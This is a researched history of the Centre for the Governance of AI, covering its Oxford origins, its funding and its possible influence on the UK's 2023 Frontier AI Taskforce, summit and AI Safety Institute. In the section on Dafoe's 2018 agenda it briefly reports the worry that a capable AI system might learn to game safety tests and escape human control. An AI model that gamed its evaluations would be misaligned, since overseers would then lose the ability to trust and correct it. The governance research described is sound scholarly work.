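# The Centre for the Governance of AI, from Oxford to the UK's 2023 frontier AI push

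## GovAI, and what the British government set up in 2023

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. Its field, AI governance, covers the rules, institutions and norms that steer how people build and use AI. GovAI grew out of two small research groups, one at Yale and one at Oxford, and spent its first years inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. GovAI left the university in 2021. In a little over six months in 2023, the British government put £100 million into an AI team, hosted the first global summit on AI safety and turned the team into a permanent institute that tests AI models. GovAI says it contributed to these efforts.

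### What GovAI does

GovAI mainly produces research. It says on its website that its central focus is the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, both now and in more extreme forms later. Its researchers study how AI developers can make responsible decisions, how governments can use regulation, what countries can achieve together, and how access to computing power affects outcomes. That last topic is called compute governance, which means using control over chips and data centres to influence AI development. In one 2023 project, GovAI researchers asked experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society to respond to 50 statements about what those companies should do, and found wide agreement on a range of safety measures. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, its researchers wrote or contributed to more than 60 pieces of work between January 2023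 and March 2024.

GovAI also advises governments and companies directly. Some of this advice is public, such as its response to the Future of Compute Review, a British government review of the country's computing needs. It gives the rest in private memos and meetings.

GovAI also runs fellowships in which people new to the field spend three months on a supervised research project and, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), "connect with a network of experts". It took 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023 and, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 74 in 2025. Research Scholars, a more senior group, stay for a year. GovAI says it aims to "develop and place AI governance talent" because governments and companies lack experts, so former fellows working in ministries are an intended result of the programme.

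GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Several of its funders came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. GovAI was not yet a legal entity, so Effective Ventures, a charity from the same movement, acted as its fiscal sponsor, providing its legal status, accounts and payroll. GovAI is now a registered American non-profit with a British subsidiary, according to the page for its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

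### From taskforce to institute

The British programme belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. In March 2023 ministers first mentioned a taskforce on foundation models, which are AI models trained on very broad data that can serve many purposes, such as the one behind ChatGPT. On 24 April the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave this Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million.

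The government's priority at that point was growth. In its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. They also talked about safety, and Donelan said that the greatest capability Britain could develop lay "in the safety and reliability of such systems". By safety they meant products that work and that the public trusts. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned mass casualties or people losing control of AI.

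The government's tone had changed six weeks later, when Sunak announced on 7 June that the UK would host an AI summit in the autumn. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the government noted that dozens of experts had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It added that Sunak had met in May with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which it called the three most advanced "frontier AI labs". On 18 June the technology investor Ian Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government named safety research ahead of the summit as a key focus for the coming months.

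When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The report came out on 7 September, the day the team took that name. By then, the Taskforce's mission was to build a research team inside government that could evaluate risk from the most advanced models. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name explicitly acknowledged that role.

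The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle many sorts of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition depends on the best models of the day, a model at the frontier one year may fall behind it the next. The government limited the summit's focus to the misuse of such models, for instance to help with a biological or cyber attack, and the loss of control over systems that do not share human values and intentions. It left misinformation, bias and job losses to other forums.

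At their worst, those two dangers are what people in this field call extreme risks, meaning harms on the scale of mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI. The UK government used "extreme" in the same sense in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, where its example of an "extreme risk" was "humanity losing control of AI completely", an outcome it also called among the most unlikely.

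The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, with a limit of about 100 participants. Twenty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration (Hogarth 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). Sunak had already announced a permanent successor to the Taskforce on 26 October (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*), and the AI Safety Institute launched on the summit's second day. The institute's job was to test advanced models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public (UK government 2023, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). It had no power to regulate and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

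*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), in Civil Service World, reported that the Taskforce's work on AI in public services and on Britain's own AI capability stayed in DSIT rather than moving into the institute. Those purposes had dominated the April announcement. Safety research had started as the lesser part, but it was given a permanent institute, which is now called the AI Security Institute and belongs to the Cabinet Office.

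The table lists these events alongside GovAI's history. GovAI dates itself to 2018 on its website, while its director, Ben Garfinkel, gives 2016 when he counts from the Yale group.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The Global Politics of AI Research Group forms at Yale |
| 2017 | The Governance of AI Program starts at Oxford |
| 2018 | Allan Dafoe founds GovAI inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
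| 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes an independent non-profit |
| March 2023 | Ministers first mention a taskforce on foundation models |
| 24 April 2023 | The Foundation Model Taskforce receives an initial £100 million |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the Taskforce |
| July 2023 | GovAI researchers and others publish "Frontier AI Regulation" |
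| 4 September 2023 | The government publishes the summit's five objectives |
| 7 September 2023 | The team becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The Bletchley summit meets; the institute launches on its second day |

### How far did GovAI shape any of this?

GovAI was far smaller than the programme it hoped to inform, but its influence can't be judged from its size alone. A department with one frontier AI researcher needs outside help, and a few well-informed people can matter a great deal there, particularly when it has five months to prepare a summit.

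But the government had many other reasons to act. Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Company chiefs had been to Downing Street, prominent experts had signed a public warning, and the leaders of the G7 had discussed AI at Hiroshima in May. The government might have done much the same if it had never heard of GovAI. So to credit GovAI with influence, the evidence has to suggest that a decision would have gone differently without GovAI, or at least that something specific in it came from GovAI, and not just that GovAI was close to the decision.

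GovAI says it was "exceptionally well-positioned to contribute". In its annual report, it says it gave British policymakers extensive advice, wrote a number of memos for them, lent staff to DSIT and offered remarks at the summit. Each of these claims needs support from another source, because the report also invites donations and doesn't name the staff or give the memos' titles, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. GovAI's account and its alumni's later work point to four kinds of link, which call for different evidence: people hired, people lent, advice given and ideas adopted.

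Tracing GovAI's influence through the people the government hired requires at least each person's name, post and start date, plus reliable dates for their time at GovAI. The start date matters because someone who joins after a decision cannot have shaped it. The person's route into government matters too, since a researcher who left GovAI years ago and came from an AI company may owe more to the company. Testimony from the people they worked for is much better evidence than a job title, which shows only that they were there. Hogarth provided such testimony about Nitarshan Rajkumar, the lone researcher in DSIT, who had paused a PhD to join in April 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce credited him with having "materially influenced" much of Britain's effort on frontier AI safety. Similar testimony about a former GovAI researcher would be stronger evidence than a long list of alumni.

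A secondment is a temporary posting in which an outside employee works inside a government department. In its first progress report, the Taskforce named two people on secondment, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, who would work on tests of AI's effects on society. Similar detail about GovAI's secondments would be useful, as would knowing who paid for them, since a charity that keeps paying a seconded employee is using its donors' money to cover the cost of government staff. GovAI says that its secondments gave DSIT "implementation capacity", which read literally means extra staff to carry out plans other people had made. But in a small team working quickly, whoever drafts the papers often ends up making decisions, so a description of the actual tasks would be more informative.

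Of the links between GovAI and the government, advice is the easiest to establish but the hardest to weigh. Ministers received responses from more than 400 individuals and organisations to their March 2023 white paper on AI regulation alone, so having sent a memo is almost no evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a dated text that recommends something specific, followed by a matching decision, preferably one that officials had not already been leaning towards and that other advisers had not also urged. GovAI's private memos do not meet this standard for now, because nobody outside can read them. But Garfinkel and a colleague, Lennart Heim, published a piece on what the summit should try to accomplish, which anyone can compare with the government's five objectives.

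The government may have taken the term "frontier AI" from the July 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation", but the link is uncertain. The law firm Bristows argued in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* that much of the summit's focus draws on the paper, which is a reasonable inference by an outsider. The government said only that its definition builds on "existing definitions used by various civil society and corporate actors", without naming them. "Frontier AI Regulation" counts a model as frontier AI only if it could have dangerous capabilities, while the government's definition rests on capability alone. The government was already writing of "frontier systems" on 7 June, a month before the paper appeared. Officials may have seen a draft, or they may have picked up the word from the companies, which were using it too.

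Even proof that the government borrowed from that paper would not show that the influence was GovAI's alone. The paper has 24 authors, and Bristows introduced it as the work of researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and others. The best evidence that the government adopted an idea from GovAI is a citation in a government document, followed by distinctive wording that had previously appeared only in GovAI's work. A general resemblance is weak evidence, because by 2023 many people held similar views, including on testing models before release. ARC Evals, a non-profit that became a Taskforce partner, had already run such tests with OpenAI and Anthropic.

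GovAI spoke at the Bletchley Park summit, which shows that the organisers wanted it there and is a mark of its standing. But nothing said at the summit could have shaped its objectives, which had been public for eight weeks, or the institute, which Sunak had already announced.

Shared acquaintances are also a poor guide to GovAI's influence, because the field was small and almost everyone in it had worked with almost everyone else. Siddarth and Jade Leung, who both co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation" with GovAI researchers, later joined the Taskforce's work. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced Leung's recruitment from OpenAI in its second progress report. Their co-authorship does not show that GovAI got them their posts or that they took its views with them. Common funders and a common background in effective altruism raise the same difficulty, since people who read the same things and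 take money from the same foundations tend to agree, whether or not any of them has persuaded the others.

By 30 October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, and GovAI was not one of them. This is weak evidence that GovAI lacked influence with officials, because the Taskforce was listing technical organisations, most of which could help it build or run tests. GovAI mainly does policy research, so it would have been an odd fit for the list however much officials used its work.

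## The research group at Yale and Oxford, 2016 to 2020

GovAI traces its history to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which Allan Dafoe ran at Yale from 2016. Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science who studied the causes of peace and stability. He also taught a seminar on the global politics of AI, and one of its students later wrote *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018). In the acknowledgements, the student thanked Dafoe and friends and mentors "in several time zones", including Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung, Baobao Zhang and Remco Zwetsloot. All four also worked with Dafoe's team at Oxford.

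Dafoe moved to Oxford gradually. In 2017 he was still on the Yale faculty but was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The host who introduced his talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston that year said he was involved in building an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at FHI. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Yale $299,320 for his research. According to *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*, a grant notice from Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, the money would pay for two full-time research assistants and for Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he worked in Oxford. In late October, *Allan Dafoe*, a listing on Oxford's events site OxTalks, still gave his affiliation as Yale. By May 2018, when Wiblin and Harris (2018) published a podcast interview with him, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the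 world*, he was a senior research fellow at Oxford. Open Philanthropy gave Oxford a further £323,646 for the same work after he left Yale.

Dafoe joined FHI at Oxford in 2017 to establish the Governance of AI Program, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In 2018 the program took the name Center for the Governance of AI, at first with the American spelling. GovAI wrote in its annual report for that year that the new name was partly meant to signal its past and planned growth. It then had five full-time researchers, and it stayed inside FHI with the same director.

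This is why sources give different founding years. Garfinkel counts from the Yale group in 2016, Sandberg from the Oxford programme in 2017, and GovAI's website from the new name in 2018. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, also uses 2018. The sources agree on what happened, but the choice of year affects what GovAI can take credit for, because some of its best-known early work began before it had the name. In 2017, for example, FHI held the workshop that led to a much-cited report on the malicious use of AI, published in 2018. Sandberg also gives two dates for the group's first research agenda, placing it among the events of 2017 in his text and dating it to 2018 in his footnote.

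### The Future of Humanity Institute as host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Its central subject was existential risk, which Sandberg describes as the ways humanity could go extinct early or lose its long-term potential. FHI turned to AI gradually. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines far more capable than people. In January 2011, FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, gave a talk.

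FHI's interest in governance followed from its interest in safety. Even if researchers found a way to build advanced AI safely, a developer in a hurry might not use it. Three FHI researchers, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams trade off safety against speed and a winner-takes-all contest can push them towards haste. Whether developers give in to that pressure depends on rules, agreements and politics, and FHI had few people who studied those. Dafoe was a specialist in international relations.

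The team that became GovAI worked from the start inside FHI, an institute mainly concerned with catastrophe on the largest scale. FHI also had close ties to effective altruism, and Sandberg says that the two shaped each other and that effective altruism influenced how FHI chose its topics. Neither fact shows what GovAI's researchers believed. Garfinkel, for example, spent part of 2020 criticising the standard arguments about AI catastrophe.

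Sandberg's report is the fullest account of life at FHI, but he calls it a kind of oral history and says it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". He had worked at the institute for most of its existence and wrote the report as FHI closed, after a long dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The report does not include the faculty's side of the dispute.

Dafoe's team benefited from being at Oxford. The team's annual reports mention growing links with the university's politics and computer science departments and its new institute for AI ethics. Oxford also brought in doctoral students, and speakers such as the security expert Bruce Schneier and the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig came to the team's public events. When GovAI launched its fellowship in 2019, more than 250 people applied and five got places, according to GovAI, and the Oxford name presumably helped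 attract them. FHI, which had about 40 staff at its peak, left its subgroups largely free to run themselves, and by Sandberg's account Dafoe's became the largest of them.

The drawbacks of being at Oxford were mostly administrative. Sandberg complains of "rigid rules and slow decision-making" and repeats an office joke about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also says that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines outside philosophy. He does not apply this to GovAI in particular, but it must have affected a team that wanted political scientists, lawyers and historians more than most. In 2020, the faculty froze fundraising and hiring. GovAI left the university the following year, and Sandberg says it did so to escape the faculty's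 restrictions.

He accepts some of the blame on FHI's behalf, writing that it did not put enough effort into university politics and several times made "serious missteps" in communicating with other parts of Oxford.

The freeze is hard to see in GovAI's own numbers. The core team grew from five researchers in 2018 to seven in 2019 and nine in 2020. GovAI thanked the university warmly in its annual report for 2020 and did not mention a freeze, but this proves little because the team still depended on the faculty and had good reason to be polite.

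### The people

A photograph in Sandberg's report, marking the programme's launch in 2017, shows Dafoe, Bostrom, Garfinkel, Leung, Flynn and Zhang. Flynn had a law degree from Yale and, Bostrom recalled, first volunteered at FHI for the lowest-level office tasks.

Dafoe directed the team throughout these years. According to his profile on GovAI's website, he founded the centre and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

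Leung's role is harder to establish, though it matters because she later took senior posts in the British government. GovAI's website profile *Jade Leung* describes her as helping to "co-found and lead" the organisation as head of research and partnerships. Yet in its 2018 report GovAI introduced her as one of two recent hires who filled one and a half project manager posts between them, and in the history on its website it names only Dafoe as founder. These descriptions can all be true, since she was there for the launch of the Oxford programme and on the staff in the year it became a centre, but GovAI did not call her a co-founder until after the 2018 report. She finished her doctorate in 2019, with a thesis on who will govern AI, and GovAI listed her as an affiliate in its 2020 report. She had therefore left the core team at least two years before the Taskforce recruited her, and she worked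 at OpenAI in between.

Markus Anderljung was the other project manager. When he posted the 2018 annual report online, in *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) annual report*, he gave his title as head of operations and policy engagement, so a team of five researchers already had someone whose job included dealing with policymakers. He also handled enquiries from people who wanted to join and began to publish his own research.

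Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's director, was a researcher on the team from its early days and became a doctoral scholar in 2019. He and Dafoe wrote about whether new technologies favour attackers or defenders. In a 2020 podcast interview, he argued that the classic case for catastrophic AI accidents relies on vaguely defined ideas and toy thought experiments, though he still thought work on AI governance was very valuable.

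Toby Shevlane joined as a researcher in 2019. With Dafoe he studied whether publishing AI research does more to help people who want to misuse it or people trying to stop them. Jeffrey Ding wrote a 2018 report on China's AI strategy that newspapers cited widely. He also translated Chinese writing on AI for a weekly newsletter, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019.

GovAI also had a looser network of affiliates and collaborators around this core, 16 in 2019 and 21 in 2020. Some worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. Several, including Zwetsloot, Flynn and Helen Toner, worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. GovAI listed its affiliates' publications in its annual reports, which makes its output in these years look larger than the core team's. It was open about this. When it listed a 2020 report on trustworthy AI development with 59 authors,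 it noted that OpenAI researchers had led the work and that three GovAI researchers and six affiliates were among the authors.

### The money

Most of the money for Dafoe's team came from Open Philanthropy, much of it through FHI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI's income was then about £1 million a year, so a grant of £1.6 million was large. The funder admired Bostrom, regarded *Superintelligence* as the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date, and wanted to strengthen the effective altruism community. But it worried that FHI depended heavily on Bostrom, that junior researchers got little supervision and that the institute had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy". Some of the grant went to the Governance of AI Program, which would give FHI professional policy analysts.

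A much larger award came in July 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* puts it at up to £13.4 million over three years, partly to hire and keep people for the Governance of AI Program. The university's announcement, Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), described the donation as the largest in the Philosophy Faculty's history, with £6 million promised up front. GovAI's annual report gave the award as £13.3 million, without the "up to", although everything beyond the first £6 million depended on FHI hiring people. When Open Philanthropy last updated the figure, in January 2021, it had committed $12.3 million, or very roughly £9 million. Sandberg says that much of the grant was never spent, which he blames on the faculty's limited capacity to hire and then its hiring freeze.

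Other funders gave smaller sums directly for Dafoe's work. The application behind Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), a grant that GovAI already had in 2018, shows how the team presented itself to a sympathetic funder. It cited a survey in which the median AI researcher saw at least a one-in-twenty chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Dafoe promised work on four subjects:

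- Chinese AI research and policy thinking
- relations between governments and AI companies
- whether countries could verify agreements about AI
- the features of AI systems that might guide how states govern them.

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy gave GovAI another $450,000 for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*, the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American non-profit, instead of Oxford. The notice gives no reason, though the arrangement would have let GovAI avoid using the faculty's accounts in the year of the freeze.

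| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1,620,452 | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yale, for Dafoe | $299,320 | Good Ventures |
| After Dafoe left Yale | Open Philanthropy | Oxford, for Dafoe | £323,646 | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | Up to £13,428,434 | Open Philanthropy |
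| By the end of 2018 | Future of Life Institute | Dafoe's programme | $276,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| By the end of 2018 | Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund | GovAI, with Baobao Zhang | $250,000 | GovAI |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | GovAI, through the Berkeley non-profit | $450,000 | Good Ventures |

The grants made specifically for Dafoe and his team add up to about $1.7 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million. GovAI's share of the two big FHI grants would raise both figures, but neither Open Philanthropy nor FHI has published that share. GovAI also thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council for their support, without giving amounts.

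### Early contact with officials

GovAI said on its *About us* web page, during its Oxford years, that its researchers had spoken at events involving the German foreign office, the European Commission, the European Parliament, the House of Lords and the US Congress. It did not say who had spoken or when, and "events involving" could mean formal testimony or a panel with one official on it.

In Britain, the parliamentary appearances that can be traced were by people from FHI, and they began before Dafoe's programme existed. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that FHI and three allied organisations sent joint written evidence to an inquiry into robotics and AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI research fellow, was a witness at the same session, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016). In July 2017 Bostrom spoke at a meeting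 of two parliamentary groups on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?", on a panel with three other researchers, chaired by the astronomer Martin Rees. The organisers' note of the meeting is APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*.

A Lords committee on AI held its first public hearing on 10 October 2017, taking evidence from Bostrom and two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, as Wooldridge recalled in an account for the University of Oxford. The three answered the first eight of the 223 numbered questions in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. FinanceFeeds, a financial news site, summed up their advice in the headline *Academics advise UK Parliament against implementing general AI law*. Bostrom apparently said little about catastrophe. In *Artificial Intelligence?*,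 a commentator for The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, wrote that he "didn't go into the risks" in person, while FHI's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety and offered help with policy. The commentator took Bostrom's ideas seriously and urged the Lords to accept FHI's offer.

The House of Lords event on GovAI's list may have been an appearance by Bostrom. He ran FHI, not the governance team, but GovAI included his papers and speaking engagements alongside its own in its 2018 report. The speaker could also have been Dafoe, whom Sandberg names among eight FHI people invited to present to the UK Parliament, without giving a date or subject. If GovAI meant Bostrom, he accounted for most of its early contact with British politicians.

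People outside FHI were also discussing the misuse of AI before its report on the subject came out. In November 2017 Lord Swinfen asked two cybersecurity specialists, from the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, whether AI researchers needed to think harder about how others might misuse their work.

GovAI's own contacts are easier to document abroad. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's security and defence subcommittee in 2018. The same year Miles Brundage, then connected with the team, wrote a paper for the parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit arguing for "conditional optimism", the view that AI could do enormous good if societies handled its technical, ethical and political problems well. Dafoe also lists a keynote to senior Canadian officials and a European Commission workshop in *Select Recorded Talks*.

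GovAI's work in Washington often concerned China. According to GovAI, Ding and Toner testified to the US Congress in 2019 about the country's AI development. With Zwetsloot, they had already warned in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as a zero-sum race between the US and China. Also in 2019, the US government asked for views on technical standards for AI, and GovAI's Peter Cihon led a joint reply with groups at Berkeley and Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. In a separate report, Cihon argued that the main standards bodies might neglect policy goals such as safe deployment, and that leading AI laboratories were absent from their work.

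In 2020 Anderljung, Stefan Torges and the rest of the team responded to the European Commission's consultation on its AI white paper. They supported the Commission's plan for an "ecosystem of trust" and said such measures could reduce risks to the safety and rights of Europeans. GovAI's summary of this advice does not mention extinction, which was prominent in the Future of Life Institute application. The difference arose because the Commission had asked about its own proposals. But it makes the team's influence harder to trace, because many other organisations could have said the same thing about safety and rights.

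The two government consultations that GovAI highlighted in these years were American and European. The best lead on links with Whitehall is Sandberg's remark that several junior FHI researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. He dates this to the institute's final years, from 2020 onwards, and does not name the researchers or the departments.

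## What GovAI studied before 2023

GovAI's early research is public, but little of what it told officials in those years is. Much of that research takes up questions from *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), an agenda of about fifty pages for a field that barely existed. Dafoe finished a first draft in July 2017 and published the full version in August 2018. He wrote most of it himself and thanked a long list of people for their help, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. A footnote cites an essay on "AI nationalism" that Ian Hogarth had published two months earlier, so Dafoe had read Hogarth five years before Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce. The footnote is not evidence that Hogarth had read Dafoe.

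### The 2018 agenda

Dafoe distinguished AI governance from AI safety, which deals with the technical questions of how to build AI. He focused on extreme risks, but explained in the preface that he did not mean to imply they were likely. He wrote that such risks often need attention early and that markets are less likely to deal with them. He was also writing for readers who already prioritized extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community".

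No AI system in 2018 posed these risks, so Dafoe had to explain why they were already worth studying. He started with a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent saw about a 10% chance that AI would outdo humans at every task within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two. Dafoe warned that the respondents were not expert forecasters and that their estimates were not especially reliable. But he thought the change could be as large as the nuclear or even the industrial revolution, and that even a 10% chance of such a change justified some preparation.

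He then described a scenario, set a year in the future, in which a leading laboratory sees that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber operations, persuasion or AI research itself within six to 24 months. Nobody would know exactly which abilities would come first, how to build the system safely or what plan for using it would be best for the world. Dafoe defined the governance problem as preparing for that situation and others with similar stakes. In such a scenario, early work matters because two years is a short time in which to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution. Dafoe had already written in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk description from his time at Yale, that the world needed solutions by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

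He also argued that nobody had much incentive to do this work. The harm from a badly handled technology would fall largely on people in other countries and later generations who had no part in building it, so neither companies nor governments would do enough to prevent it.

Dafoe named four possible sources of catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian government very hard to overthrow.
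- Sudden shifts in military power could lead to war between great powers, perhaps nuclear war.
- AI systems far more capable than people could act against human values, and might cause human extinction.
- Constant competition could force everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up.

Only one of these involves AI systems that act against human values. The others could happen with AI systems that do exactly what their owners want, which explains why a political scientist thought his discipline had something to offer.

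Dafoe divided the field into three parts and compared them to the work of planning a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like finding out how strong steel is and what it costs. Studying the politics of AI is like understanding how developers, residents and businesses will fight or cooperate, and studying ideal governance is like working out what the best city would look like.

On the technical landscape, Dafoe mainly wanted to know how quickly powerful abilities would arrive and in what order. Gradual progress would give governments warning, but a sudden jump might not. A jump could come from an "overhang", a large stock of some input, such as computing power, that suddenly becomes far more useful after a breakthrough elsewhere. He asked researchers to measure what he took to be the main inputs (computing power, talent, data, insight and money) and to model how progress depends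 on them. He cited an estimate by Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, that the computing power behind leading AI systems was doubling every three and a half months.

Dafoe also asked how much safety would cost. If developers could reliably prevent catastrophe for 1% to 10% of a system's development cost, the problem would be easy. At 10% to 100%, the outcome would depend on whether companies had good reasons to pay. Above 100%, preventing catastrophe would be like flying to the moon without a test launch. The cost matters politically because developers in a race have more reason to skip expensive precautions. Dafoe also warned that people overseeing a very capable system might not recognise its faults, and that the system might learn to game the tests.

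The politics of AI took up more of the agenda than ideal governance did. On domestic politics, Dafoe asked whether autonomous weapons would let a dictator rule without soldiers' consent, and what might shift public opinion. His example was Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence agencies knew of Soviet progress and the Eisenhower administration tried to play it down, yet public alarm changed US technology policy within months. Dafoe asked when governments and publics would have "AI Sputnik" moments. In 2023, Donelan compared ChatGPT to Sputnik.

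Dafoe thought international security was potentially the most important topic. He asked when a state would take control of AI research or close it off, what legal tools it could use, what would start a race, and how countries could get out of one. Like his colleagues at FHI, he worried that competitors in a race would trade safety for speed, and he thought it plausible, though unproven, that races are more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. If so, leading developers should arguably stop their technology from spreading, which conflicts with the tradition of open science in which most AI researchers had trained.

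Dafoe described four kinds of international body that could help end or avoid an AI race. He called the first, a safety agency that only set standards, "almost certainly worth pursuing". A more powerful body could also check compliance and authorise sanctions, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization do. A third could enforce the rules itself. The most ambitious would develop the dangerous technology on the world's behalf and hold a monopoly on it. He expected AI to be harder to control by agreement than some other technologies, because compliance is difficult to define and check, and because a country that cheated might quickly gain a decisive advantage. Other factors could make agreement easier. Countries might come to fear an unrestricted race, and he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms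 races.

Ideal governance was the least developed part, as Dafoe admitted. He asked which values different peoples share, and what institutions could keep AI safe without becoming a danger themselves. Safety might require central control of AI development or extensive surveillance of AI projects, but a tyrant could take over a body with that much power. He wanted researchers to find the least intrusive arrangement that would work. He also saw an advantage in starting early, because people who do not yet know who will get rich from AI may be more willing to promise to share the wealth. Much of this was far from anything a minister could use, such as his reference to the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon".

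In later slides, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth part, policy, which he defined as turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions". This policy work developed slowly. Between 2019 and 2022, GovAI's researchers mostly used surveys, history and law to try to answer particular questions from the agenda.

### Who controls a powerful technology

Jade Leung argued in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), that AI belongs to a small class of technologies whose politics follow a pattern. These "strategic general purpose technologies", as she called them, have many uses, can create vast wealth and matter to national security, so governments, companies and researchers all want a say in them.

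She gave governments, companies and researchers their own goals, resources and constraints, and traced how they helped or hindered one another as a technology matured. Governments and companies both pay for research and need the researchers' skills. Governments come to depend on companies for the best commercial products, but try to stop companies and researchers from passing the technology to foreign rivals. Companies sometimes face a backlash from staff and the public when they sell to the state.

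To test this account, Leung rated seven technologies for economic value, relevance to security and range of uses, and chose the three with the best overall ratings: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She studied all three in the United States, using laws, presidential directives, company reports and earlier scholarship. She left out nuclear technology because it has too few uses, and microprocessors because she rated their relevance to security as low. That low rating looks like a mistake now that the US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

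She then applied the model to AI. In the first phase, from 1956 to 2012, the US military paid for much of the research, and in the second, companies took over. In 2017, Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.9 billion, while the US government's 2019 budget put $5.3 billion into autonomous and unmanned systems. The comparison is loose because the companies' figures cover all their research, but Leung did not rely on it to conclude that the state had never built up a capacity for AI innovation to match that of companies and researchers.

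Leung made three predictions:

- The US government would increasingly use tools such as export controls to restrain AI companies and researchers. She expected these to work poorly on software, because controls on cryptography had failed to stop its spread.
- Companies would split into those that worked with the military and those that refused. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to process drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Anduril, a defence start-up, then began work on the project.
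- Researchers would lose influence as companies grew. The Google protest had succeeded, but staff at Amazon failed to stop sales of face recognition to the police, and staff at Microsoft failed to end its work for the US immigration agency.

The first prediction has held up well, although the most important controls, introduced in October 2022, applied to chips and chipmaking equipment. The second has too, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons. The third is more doubtful. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed, and he returned within days. This showed that researchers had power, though not over the kind of ethical issue Leung had in mind.

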